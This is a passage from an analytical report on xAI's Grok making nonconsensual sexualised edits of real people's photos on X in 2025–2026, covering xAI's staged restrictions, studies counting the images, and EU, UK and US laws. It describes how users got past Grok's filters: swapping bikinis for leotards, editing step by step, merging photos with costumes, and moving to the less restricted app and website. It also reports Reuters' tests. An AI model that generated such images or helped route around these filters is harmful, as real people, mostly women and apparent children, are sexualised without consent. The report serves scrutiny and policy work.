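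h · T > b · T

A slow repair is not in itself a reason to leave a harmful feature running, because the length of the repair cancels out. In practice, a long pause has a somewhat greater downside, because some users leave and never return. The time and money needed matter more when deciding whether to repair the feature or remove it for good. A repair is worthwhile only if people will use the repaired version for long enough to justify them.

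By this measure, Google's pause is harder to defend than Meta's removal. A picture of a Black soldier in a Nazi uniform can offend people or mislead a child, but most adults can see that it is inaccurate. To prevent such pictures, Google also stopped everyone from making harmless pictures of nurses and families for at least six months. Much of the harm Google avoided was probably to its own reputation.

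Google could instead have switched off the tuning that made Gemini show a range of people, and accepted the old stereotypes for a while. An engineer could have done this in minutes if the tuning consisted of hidden instructions, but it would have been much harder if the tuning was part of the model's training. The long wait suggests either that it was part of the training or that Google wanted to be very sure before trying again.

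In Meta's case, the feature harmed people who had not chosen to use it and gained nothing from it, and better pictures would not have reduced that harm. Meta could also have foreseen the objection without testing any software. SAG-AFTRA had rejected an opt-out as unworkable nine months earlier, during the dispute over copyrighted characters in Sora, so Meta would probably have learned of the objection if it had asked the union before the launch.

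## Restricting access in steps: Grok and pictures of real people

In January 2026 xAI faced worldwide complaints that strangers were using Grok to undress real people in photos. Google and Meta each withdrew a whole function, but xAI kept image editing running and restricted it in two steps, five days apart. Each step applied to only some of the ways to access Grok, so a user who was refused could often get the picture by opening a different app.

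### An edit button on other people's photos

X, formerly Twitter, belonged to xAI at the time, and Elon Musk controlled both. On December 25, 2025, Musk invited X's users to try editing images with Grok. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), hovering over a picture on X now brought up an "Edit Image" icon, and users could type a change into a box and get an altered copy in seconds. Musk's demonstration added two children to a photo of a couple. The function was on by default, nobody could opt out, and X did not notify people when strangers edited their pictures.

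Users could also reply to somebody's post, tag Grok's public @Grok account, and describe the change they wanted. The account then posted the result in the same thread. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) quotes "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as typical requests. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that complaints were arriving in large numbers by January 3.

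Some early coverage mistook Grok's own posts for a response from xAI. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that the company itself had said nothing for days, and that a user had prompted Grok to write one of the posts, which apologised for a picture, posted on December 28, of two girls in sexualised clothing who looked between 12 and 16. Another post said "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", but Grok can generate such a statement whether or not xAI is fixing anything.

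On December 31 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. According to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), @Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million, 14 times as many, in the nine days that began with them. The edit button was less than a week old, so use would have grown anyway, but probably not by that much.

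Musk first responded by threatening users, writing that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X said it removed such material and permanently suspended accounts, TechSpot reported. That policy depends on X acting on reports, which it often didn't do. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, describes what happened to Maddie, a 23-year-old student who had posted a photo of herself with her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and a second had it replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the pictures and got no answer. When she reported another post by one of the two users, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules.

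### What xAI had decided before the launch

In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 *Washington Post* investigation, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin trace the weak limits to decisions xAI made in the spring and summer of 2025. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some anonymously, and obtained internal documents. Musk and the two companies did not answer their detailed questions, so the account comes mostly from people who had left.

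Grok was far less popular than ChatGPT, and Musk pressed staff to close the gap. In meetings he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. Staff who helped shape Grok's replies were given a waiver to agree to, which covered work with sexual and other disturbing content.

xAI had at first told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the model wouldn't learn to make it. By the summer it had relaxed that rule, and one person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-generated nudes was fine. Companies use such labels to tune a model, so this decision could affect what Grok was able and inclined to draw before any filter came into play. The same person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 percent of them.

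For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. The team was also supposed to stop people from building cyberweapons. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the image tools could produce illegal sexual pictures of children or celebrities, but they had trouble finding out which team at xAI to tell. Shane Jones had faced similar obstacles at Microsoft. In early December, a few weeks before the edit button appeared, three of the senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

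The public had also given warning in June 2025, when a post on X about Grok's edits of real women drew more than 27 million views.

So xAI had good reason to expect what happened, but it is harder to say whether anyone there wanted it. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, Virginia's attorney general argued that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). The company did gain attention. Daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 percent higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December, and X's head of product announced record engagement on January 6. But a two-person safety team and a hurried launch could have led to the same pictures without anyone planning them.

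### One reply in place of four steps

Before Grok, someone who wanted a fake nude of a real person had to find a suitable tool, obtain and upload a photo, generate the picture in private, and post it. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) argue in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that X combined these four steps into one. The photo was already on X, the tool was in the reply box, and the finished picture was itself a public post.

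Each of the old steps took some effort and gave someone a chance to reconsider or another company a chance to refuse. On X, one corporate group was the provider, deployer and platform, and it had set loose limits in all three roles.

Combining Grok with X also made the pictures more harmful. @Grok put the fake under the victim's own post, where her followers would see it, whereas a fake on an obscure forum may never reach anyone who knows her. Other users also saw the request and could copy it. Mikomi, a costume performer quoted in The Star, tried blocking the Grok account and posting that she did not consent to edits. "Nothing works," she said, but she couldn't leave X because she needed it for her job.

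X's existing filters were poorly suited to this material. Siddiqui and colleagues explain that platforms find much child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, and a picture that Grok has just made isn't in the database.

But joining the two products also made possible a safeguard that a separate generator doesn't have. X knew which account had posted each photo, so it could have let only that account request an edit. Someone could still have saved a stranger's photo and uploaded it again, but the rule would have stopped people from editing a stranger's photo by replying to the post, and software wouldn't have had to judge whether an outfit was sexual. Months later, X added a switch to its iPhone app that lets users block Grok from editing a photo. According to AI Productivity, the switch is off by default, users have to set it for each picture,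 and X never announced it.

### Counting the pictures

@Grok posted its images publicly, so outsiders could count them. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, produced the first widely quoted figure. Oh found that during a 24-hour period on January 5 and 6, the account produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Oh also calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualised.

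The largest estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which covered the 11 days from December 29 to January 8. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted, used AI software to help classify them, and scaled up:

estimated total = (number found in the sample ÷ 20,000) × all images posted

The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of which appeared to show children. The Decoder article *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the resulting estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

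Both estimates are given to more digits than the method supports. Because the sample is so large, chance alone would move the first estimate by only about 30,000 in either direction. The second is based on 101 pictures, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the software classified every picture correctly.

The definition of a sexualised picture affects the estimate of three million more than chance does. The Center counted a photorealistic picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center did not look at the prompts. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, an invented woman in swimwear on a beach and a model's edit of her own photo could therefore all count. The estimate covers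 all sexualised pictures, and nobody knows how many of them showed a real person who had not consented.

Two other groups found similar shares. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked some of the results by hand. They put the share at 41 percent or more, which is at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, analysed about 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1. It found people in minimal clothing in 53 percent of them, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives roughly 43 percent, close to the newspaper's figure, though the samples and software were different.

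Oh's numbers fit the *Times* total less well. If 6,700 images an hour were 85 percent of Grok's output, it was posting about 7,900 an hour, but the *Times* total works out to more than 20,000 an hour. Oh may have captured only part of the account's output, in which case the well-known figure of 6,700 is too low.

X was slow to remove the pictures. On January 15, 29 percent of the sexualised pictures of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X. Others stayed available through a direct link after X took down the posts.

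### January 9: subscribers only

X then limited image generation and editing through @Grok to paying subscribers. Most reports date the change to January 9, but Conger and colleagues date it to January 8. They found that the restriction significantly reduced the number of images. Most of X's users don't pay, and someone who wants to join in with a crude joke is unlikely to subscribe to do it.

But subscribers could still have Grok undress anyone. Non-subscribers could use the Grok tab inside X, the Grok app or the Grok website, which all stayed free. Futurism, citing *Wired*, noted that the website was still producing extremely graphic sexual pictures of real people, including apparent children.

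The main argument for the paywall was that X has subscribers' card details and can identify those who break the law. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, was unconvinced because people can give false information and use temporary payment methods. He also called the logic reactive, since it helps to find offenders only after Grok has made the picture. Users had repeatedly targeted Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, and she said that many of them were already verified subscribers. Both spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*. The British prime minister's spokesperson said that the change made creating unlawful images "a premium service". xAI sent an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", when Nolan asked for comment.

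These critics were right that the paywall did not change what Grok would draw, but they gave it too little credit for reducing how many people could ask in public. It still did little to protect someone from a single persistent harasser.

### January 14: revealing clothing and national borders

On the evening of January 14, X announced that @Grok would no longer edit images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block applied to subscribers too. X also geoblocked such pictures in @Grok and the Grok tab wherever they were illegal. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the announcement said xAI would do the same in the separate app.

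| Way of reaching Grok | From January 9 | From January 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The @Grok account on X | Subscribers only; undressing still possible | Subscribers only; no edits of real people into revealing clothing |
| The Grok tab inside X | Free | Free; such pictures blocked only where illegal |
| The separate app and website | Free | Free; a geoblock promised for the app |

Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* reports that a writer tested the website the day after the announcement. The website made a picture of Musk in a bikini and then removed the bikini. The *Washington Post* found that users in the United States could still make such pictures in the app.

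*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reported that the share of images from the public @Grok account showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10 percent. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of the Grok restrictions. But the second measurement was taken on January 13 and 14, so much of the fall came before X announced its new block. X may have switched the block on early. It is also possible that the people who lost access on January 9 were mostly those making bikini pictures, which would lower the share without any filter.

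Conger and colleagues found that @Grok mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, so the filter seems to have been too narrow to cover similar clothing.

The geoblock's deeper flaw was that it depended on where the user was, even though the harm falls on the person in the picture. If a woman lives in a country that bans these images, the geoblock doesn't stop a user in a country without a ban from making them of her, and both can see the result on X.

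It does match the principle Musk stated that month, that Grok should "obey the laws of any given country or state". Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok. His statement doesn't contradict the Center's estimate, because the Center's definition includes a girl in a bikini. He also said that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately, but many of the prompts were as plain as "remove her clothes". Musk wanted Grok to keep allowing topless pictures of "imaginary adult humans", so the software had to distinguish imaginary people from real ones.

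### Testing the new limits

Reuters tested the limits soon afterwards and published the results on February 3 in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters gave Grok photos of themselves or colleagues, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, stating that the person did not consent. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) in the first batch, according to a summary by TechStory. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had also described the person as vulnerable.

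The test was small, and the reporters chose their prompts to see whether Grok would ignore a clear refusal of consent, so the 82 percent figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. The test does show that Grok wasn't acting on a statement that the person in the photo hadn't agreed, which is the most useful information a prompt could contain.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported from the same test that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the same large numbers. The chatbot still complied with requests in private, so X had fixed only the publicly visible part of the problem.

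Another check around that time found that obvious requests to undress women now tended to fail, but Grok would still undress men, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. This suggested that the new filters were too narrowly based on the complaints, since a rule based on consent would have treated men and women the same.

### Two million conversations after the restrictions

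Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology did the most careful study of what got past the January limits. In late 2025 they asked X for data under a European law that gives researchers access, but X refused. So they set up ten accounts that opened @Grok's page of replies at random times each day and collected the roughly 20 conversations visible there. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. Between February 19 and March 27, 2026, they collected 2,039,067 conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image made by Grok. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of those.

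The researchers then used an AI model that reads both text and images to search for conversations in which the user had explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok had supplied it. One researcher checked all 2,643 flagged conversations by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the photo, so consent was possible. Without those cases, the share is 2.94 percent.

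The true share may be higher. The researchers expect that the model missed few cases, because in a check of 200 conversations it caught about 98 percent of the cases that human annotators identified. But the model had already flagged half of those 200 conversations, compared with only about one in 19 in the full data. A single miss among the 100 unflagged conversations would produce the 98 percent rate. If the model also missed one in 100 of the 47,398 unflagged conversations in the full data, there were about 470 more cases, and the share was closer to 4 percent. One miss is far too few for a firm estimate, so this calculation only illustrates how much higher the share could be.

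The cases were spread over time. On most days the share was in the low single digits, with a peak slightly above 6 percent. The sample covers only part of what @Grok posted, but it contains an average of 41 confirmed cases a day.

Software sorted the successful requests by type, and one conversation could fall under several:

| What the user asked for | Share of the 1,526 conversations |
|---|---|
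| More revealing clothes or more exposed skin | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit | 54.1% |
| Clothing opened or removed | 42.2% |
| Added props or effects, such as wetness | 25.5% |
| A different pose or camera angle | 20.2% |
| A different material, such as transparent cloth | 14.7% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |

Swimwear is near the bottom of the list, although bikinis had come to symbolize the scandal. The list includes only requests that succeeded, so a working block on bikinis would produce this pattern. X's filter probably did what the company announced, and users got similar pictures by asking for something else.

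Three quarters of the conversations involved two or more of the types. Users often changed a photo a little at a time, and a request to open two buttons or turn the subject around can look harmless when a filter checks it alone. Some users supplied a picture of a person and another of a costume, and asked Grok to combine them. To catch such requests, a filter would have to check the whole conversation and all the images in it. OpenAI partly does this by checking the prompt and the uploaded photo together.

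In 85.9 percent of the conversations the user targeted one person, and 80.9 percent of all targets appeared to be women. The singer Billie Eilish and the actor Sydney Sweeney came up most often, with 28 conversations each, and Musk was also among the most frequent targets. The researchers classed 22.7 percent of targets as private individuals, but this is their least reliable figure. The model that assigned the labels was right only 52 percent of the time in a test, and human annotators often disagreed about who was a private person and who made a living from posting online. The researchers treat the figure as a minimum because some people in other categories may have been private individuals. But some people labeled as private could also have been mislabeled, so the data support only a rough estimate of about a quarter.

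The study shows that X's January measures did not stop intimate pictures of real people on @Grok, the part of Grok that X had restricted most. By then, only subscribers could use @Grok for images, and the block on revealing clothing was supposed to cover all of them.

Fontana and colleagues can't tell whether the measures reduced the problem, because they have no data from before January 9. Their 3 percent isn't comparable to the Center's 65 percent, because the Center counted any picture of a person in swimwear, whatever the prompt, while the Delft group required an explicit request for an intimate picture of a real person. If a woman posted her own beach photo and asked Grok for a better sunset, only the Center would count the result. The Center also counted images, while the Delft group counted conversations. A proper comparison would require applying the Delft method to posts from early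 January, many of which users or X have since deleted.

### Later checks

In April, X added Grok's image editing to the tool for writing a post, where users can alter a picture before they publish it. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* contrasts this with the earlier design, in which anyone could request an edit under someone else's post. The new design encourages people to edit their own photos but doesn't prevent them from uploading someone else's.

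The same month, NBC News found dozens of sexualised pictures of real people users had shared on X over the previous month, according to NewsX. That is far fewer than the January counts, but reporters looking for examples will find only some of them, and the Delft sample had averaged 41 cases a day in the weeks before.

In June, *Wired* found that the Grok website was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women, IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Some looked like photographs and others were stylised. Users had learned to describe a scene indirectly instead of asking for it outright, according to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). After *Wired* asked about the pictures, some disappeared. Canada's privacy commissioner, whose office was investigating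 xAI, had seen no evidence by then that the new limits worked.

### Punishing the people who ask

Throughout the year the company kept to Musk's first position, that the user is at fault. In July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). When the two states sued in November, the company, by then called SpaceXSI, said that explicit images of real people made without consent had no place in Grok and that people who try to make them should be prosecuted.

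The Delft study gives this approach some support. Only 839 users, 4.2 percent of those who asked Grok for an image, accounted for all the confirmed cases, and nine of them accounted for a fifth. Suspending those nine would have been easy and effective. X also had their payment details, so they were the sort of users the paywall was meant to make accountable. Yet they averaged 34 confirmed cases each in just over five weeks, counting only the conversations the researchers collected.

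The other difficulty is that 669 of the 839 users appear in the data only once. Even if X had suspended those 669 the same day, each would already have published a picture.

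## What regulators, legislatures, app stores and payment companies add

In January 2026 xAI could decide how far to restrict Grok, and it kept image editing running. It lost part of that choice in the European Union on December 2, 2026, when a ban on AI systems that make intimate pictures without consent began to apply. Platform regulators, national governments, US states, app stores and card processors can also impose limits on image companies, though several of these limits have been slower or weaker than they looked.

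### What the EU banned

The ban was added to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new wording, which covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The exception requires the person's consent to that particular use of the software, and the consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Posting a holiday photo on a public account doesn't meet this test. A second clause bans systems that make child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

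The law applies to a provider in two situations. The first is when the system is intended for making nude images of real people. The second is when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that a user can get without significant technical changes, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. A ban on every model able to make these images would have outlawed most of the industry, because almost any good image model could make them if nothing stopped it.

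The recitals, or explanatory notes, of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, list safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts, classifying output and acting on reports of abuse. Together, these are close to the safety stack that OpenAI describes. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art, "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of a forbidden picture, and account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. If a provider blocked "remove her clothes" after a news story but left "take her clothes off" working, it would have trouble arguing that the second phrase was unforeseeable.

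The law does not set an acceptable failure rate. OpenAI's rate of about half a percent on adversarial sexual prompts would probably count as adequate, and Grok's 82 percent in Reuters' test would be hard to defend, but a regulator will have to draw the line somewhere between them. Because the standard depends on the state of the art, a generator with passable filters in 2026 might break the law with the same filters two years later, even if the law hasn't changed.

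A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so an advertising agency whose software produces a nude by accident has not broken it. Private users aren't deployers under the AI Act, so a man who uses a tool at home to make a fake nude from a neighbour's photo is dealt with under criminal law, while the company that supplied the tool is accountable under the Act.

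National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission published draft guidelines on how to comply the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027, so companies had to comply before the guidelines were final.

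### Swimwear and other pictures outside the ban

This ban would not cover the picture of the colleague on the beach in a swimsuit. The recitals define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and exclude partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. For the same reason, the ban would not cover many of Grok's pictures from January 2026, such as those of women in bikinis.

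*Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), an April 2026 brief for the research group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the planned ban but urged lawmakers to make sure that it would not affect legitimate uses. In the final text, lawmakers deliberately exempted cartoons, virtual fitting rooms that show no intimate parts, and consensual medical simulations. Doctors may also use such software on a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. Only brightening an existing nude photo or changing its background does not count as "manipulating" it under the ban, because the edit doesn't expose anything more. Lawmakers relied on these limits when they argued that the ban was a proportionate restriction on free expression.

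A ban on sexualised clothing would have covered far more of what upset people about Grok. But it would have required software and regulators to use the same definition of when a bathing suit is sexual. X's January filter drew that line badly, mostly refusing bikinis but allowing leotards. A rule against putting any real person into any picture without their consent would avoid that problem, but it would also ban political cartoons that look realistic.

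Data protection law may reach some pictures that the ban leaves out. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* describes a joint statement representing 61 privacy authorities worldwide. The statement covers "defamatory depictions" and other harmful content showing real people, as well as intimate images. But it restates existing duties and creates no new penalty.

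### Nine sites still online

Mantzarlis and a colleague found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect (*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) attributes the same count to a German think tank working for Green members of the European Parliament, so the two reports probably draw on the same research. The tenth site, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline.

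Most of the sites appeared to rely on checkboxes and pop-up warnings asking users to confirm that they had consent. Mantzarlis tested ten sites by uploading a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

Strictly, that test could not show a violation, because an invented woman isn't an identifiable person. A site might in theory have recognised that the woman wasn't real, though nothing suggests that any did. The obvious next test would use a real person's photo, but a researcher who did that without permission would be committing the abuse under investigation. Mantzarlis suggests letting testers use photos that volunteers have donated for the purpose, or giving regulators a full view of how the sites process uploads. The first idea fits the law well,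 because the site would not know that the volunteer had consented. If it relied only on a ticked box and went ahead, the test would show that it doesn't check for consent.

The European Commission has already criticised a similar practice under another law. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) reports that the Commission, in its preliminary findings against Pornhub and three other pornography sites, objected to their reliance on visitors simply declaring that they are adults. A user who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate has even more reason to make a false declaration than a 15-year-old who is curious about pornography.

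The maximum fine sounds severe, but it is much smaller for the companies most likely to break the rule. For a large company with worldwide annual turnover *T*, the maximum is

max(€35 million, 0.07 · T)

For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky explains, it is whichever amount is lower:

min(€35 million, 0.07 · T)

A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of €700 million, while a nudification site with €2 million in turnover would face at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. An order to withdraw the software would hurt such a site more, if the authorities could find out who ran it.

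Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been targeted by deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The warning is fair, but it was too early to judge enforcement, because no authority could have investigated and fined anyone within a day. Ireland's AI Office, which has an important role because Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland, was only five months old.

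The quickest way to enforce the ban may be through the larger companies that the sites depend on, because these companies have known addresses, staff who respond to inquiries, and far more to lose than €140,000. Mantzarlis found that the sites still used services from Cloudflare and Google, that at least two sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, and that the platform behind one was advertising on Meta. On December 2 the Commission sent formal questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading.

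### The risk reports that left out Grok

The Commission raised those questions under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an older EU law that regulates online platforms. The largest platforms must assess the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content, and take measures to reduce them. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover, slightly less than under the new ban.

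The Commission opened a DSA case about Grok on X on January 26, 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published before the scandal mentioned or assessed Grok.

Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a system related to it. In either case, X should have assessed Grok, even though X might say that it was another company's product and didn't belong in a report about X. This conclusion seems right at least for the @Grok account, which published its pictures in X's threads. The argument is harder to make for the separate Grok app, whose pictures may never reach X.

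The reports also treated child safety mostly as a question of which users were children. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on X a "low risk item". A risk assessment would have required X to write down what Grok could do and what the company intended to do about it, though it would not have stopped anyone by itself. The Act also requires large platforms to do an assessment before they launch a function likely to have a critical impact on these risks, and a button that let strangers edit any photo on X probably qualified.

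Recent cases suggest that the Commission will act on a poor assessment. It fined the shopping site Temu €200 million after finding that Temu had relied on general information about online commerce instead of studying its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. It also made a preliminary finding that Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram was "incomplete and arbitrary". Leaving an image generator out of an assessment altogether is a larger gap than either of these. Sarah K recounts both cases for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for tougher enforcement.

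They also take a long time. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and announced its preliminary findings on fraudulent advertisements on December 3, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still reply before any final decision. At the same pace, the Commission would reach preliminary findings about Grok in the second half of 2028. The Grok case is narrower and may move faster, but Vergnolle notes that the US government is pressing European regulators to scale back enforcement of the Act.

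### What Ofcom could not investigate

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X about Grok on January 5, 2026, and opened a formal investigation on January 12. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate steps to keep users from seeing it, and removed it quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

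Nine months later, Ofcom narrowed the case. According to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, Ofcom had found that X's age checks under certain conditions let accounts that had not proved their age see pornography. X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom stopped pursuing the duties on protecting children so that it could concentrate on illegal content. It made no finding on those duties and had not yet issued a provisional decision on the rest of the case.

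The repair shows that an investigation can change a product long before a ruling. But this fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok that started the case. As of that update, the part of the investigation about fake intimate pictures had led to no announced change.

Ofcom's powers also have a gap that happens to match the way xAI restricted Grok. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share material with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained on February 3 that the Act generally doesn't apply to a picture that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web. If the picture is pornographic, the provider must keep children from seeing it, but the Act does not protect the adult it depicts.

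When @Grok posted a fake nude under a woman's photo, Ofcom could investigate whether X had done enough to prevent it, but it could not investigate the creation of the same picture if the user made it in the separate Grok app. X's January restrictions were strictest on the public account and loosest in the app and on the website, so more of the remaining problem was where Ofcom had no power.

Britain has since dealt with part of this through criminal law. Since February 6, 2026, it has been an offence to create an intimate image of another person without consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares it. Bailie (2026) explains in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, that in England and Wales only magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crimes, can try these offences. South Korea is much harsher, with up to seven years in prison for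 creating a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing or watching one.

Punishing users fits xAI's own view of who is to blame, but Britain has also targeted suppliers of the tools. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on new offences that cover nudification tools. Such a law will be harder to apply to a general chatbot with weak filters than to a site that advertises undressing. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is also investigating both X and xAI. The investigation, announced on February 3, extends to how the companies developed Grok, including whether they used people's personal data lawfully.

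### Takedown duties and state laws in the United States

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is the main US federal law on fake intimate pictures. The law made it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

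Even with its 48-hour limit, the Act might not have helped Maddie, the student whose reports about Grok's bikini pictures of her went unanswered, because its definition of an intimate picture, like the EU's, centres on exposed intimate parts and sexual activity. The Act also does nothing until the person finds the picture, by which time other people have usually seen it. It doesn't require companies to prevent their software from making such pictures.

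Minnesota went further and banned the technology itself. Its law took effect on August 1, 2026, and applies to software that adds a realistic intimate body part to a picture that didn't show one. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. If a court counted each picture as a separate violation, the penalties for 100 pictures would total $50 million, whatever the company's turnover. That would threaten a small nudification business far more than an EU fine set as a percentage of turnover.

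xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law restricts speech protected by the Constitution. Minnesota replied that it had tailored the law narrowly to non-consensual sexual imagery, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). A federal judge refused twice to suspend the law, and since the second refusal on September 4 the state has been able to fine companies while the case continues, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports.

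The judge ruled mainly on the grounds that xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Neither result required deciding the free speech question. xAI has appealed. If it wins on free speech, other states will find it hard to copy the law, so companies have reason to watch the case closely even though the law covers only one state.

State attorneys general can act without a new statute. California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI on January 14, the same day X announced its block on revealing clothing, and sent the company a formal demand to stop two days later. Virginia and Oregon sued in November. Lawsuits are a slow way to get a filter changed, but they can force a company to hand over internal documents, which may eventually show what xAI's managers knew before they launched the edit button.

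### Three governments that blocked Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia restricted access to Grok over the weekend of January 10 and said the restrictions would stay until it had effective safeguards, according to NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026). The Philippines followed within days. None of the three countries had to prove in court that a particular picture was illegal before acting.

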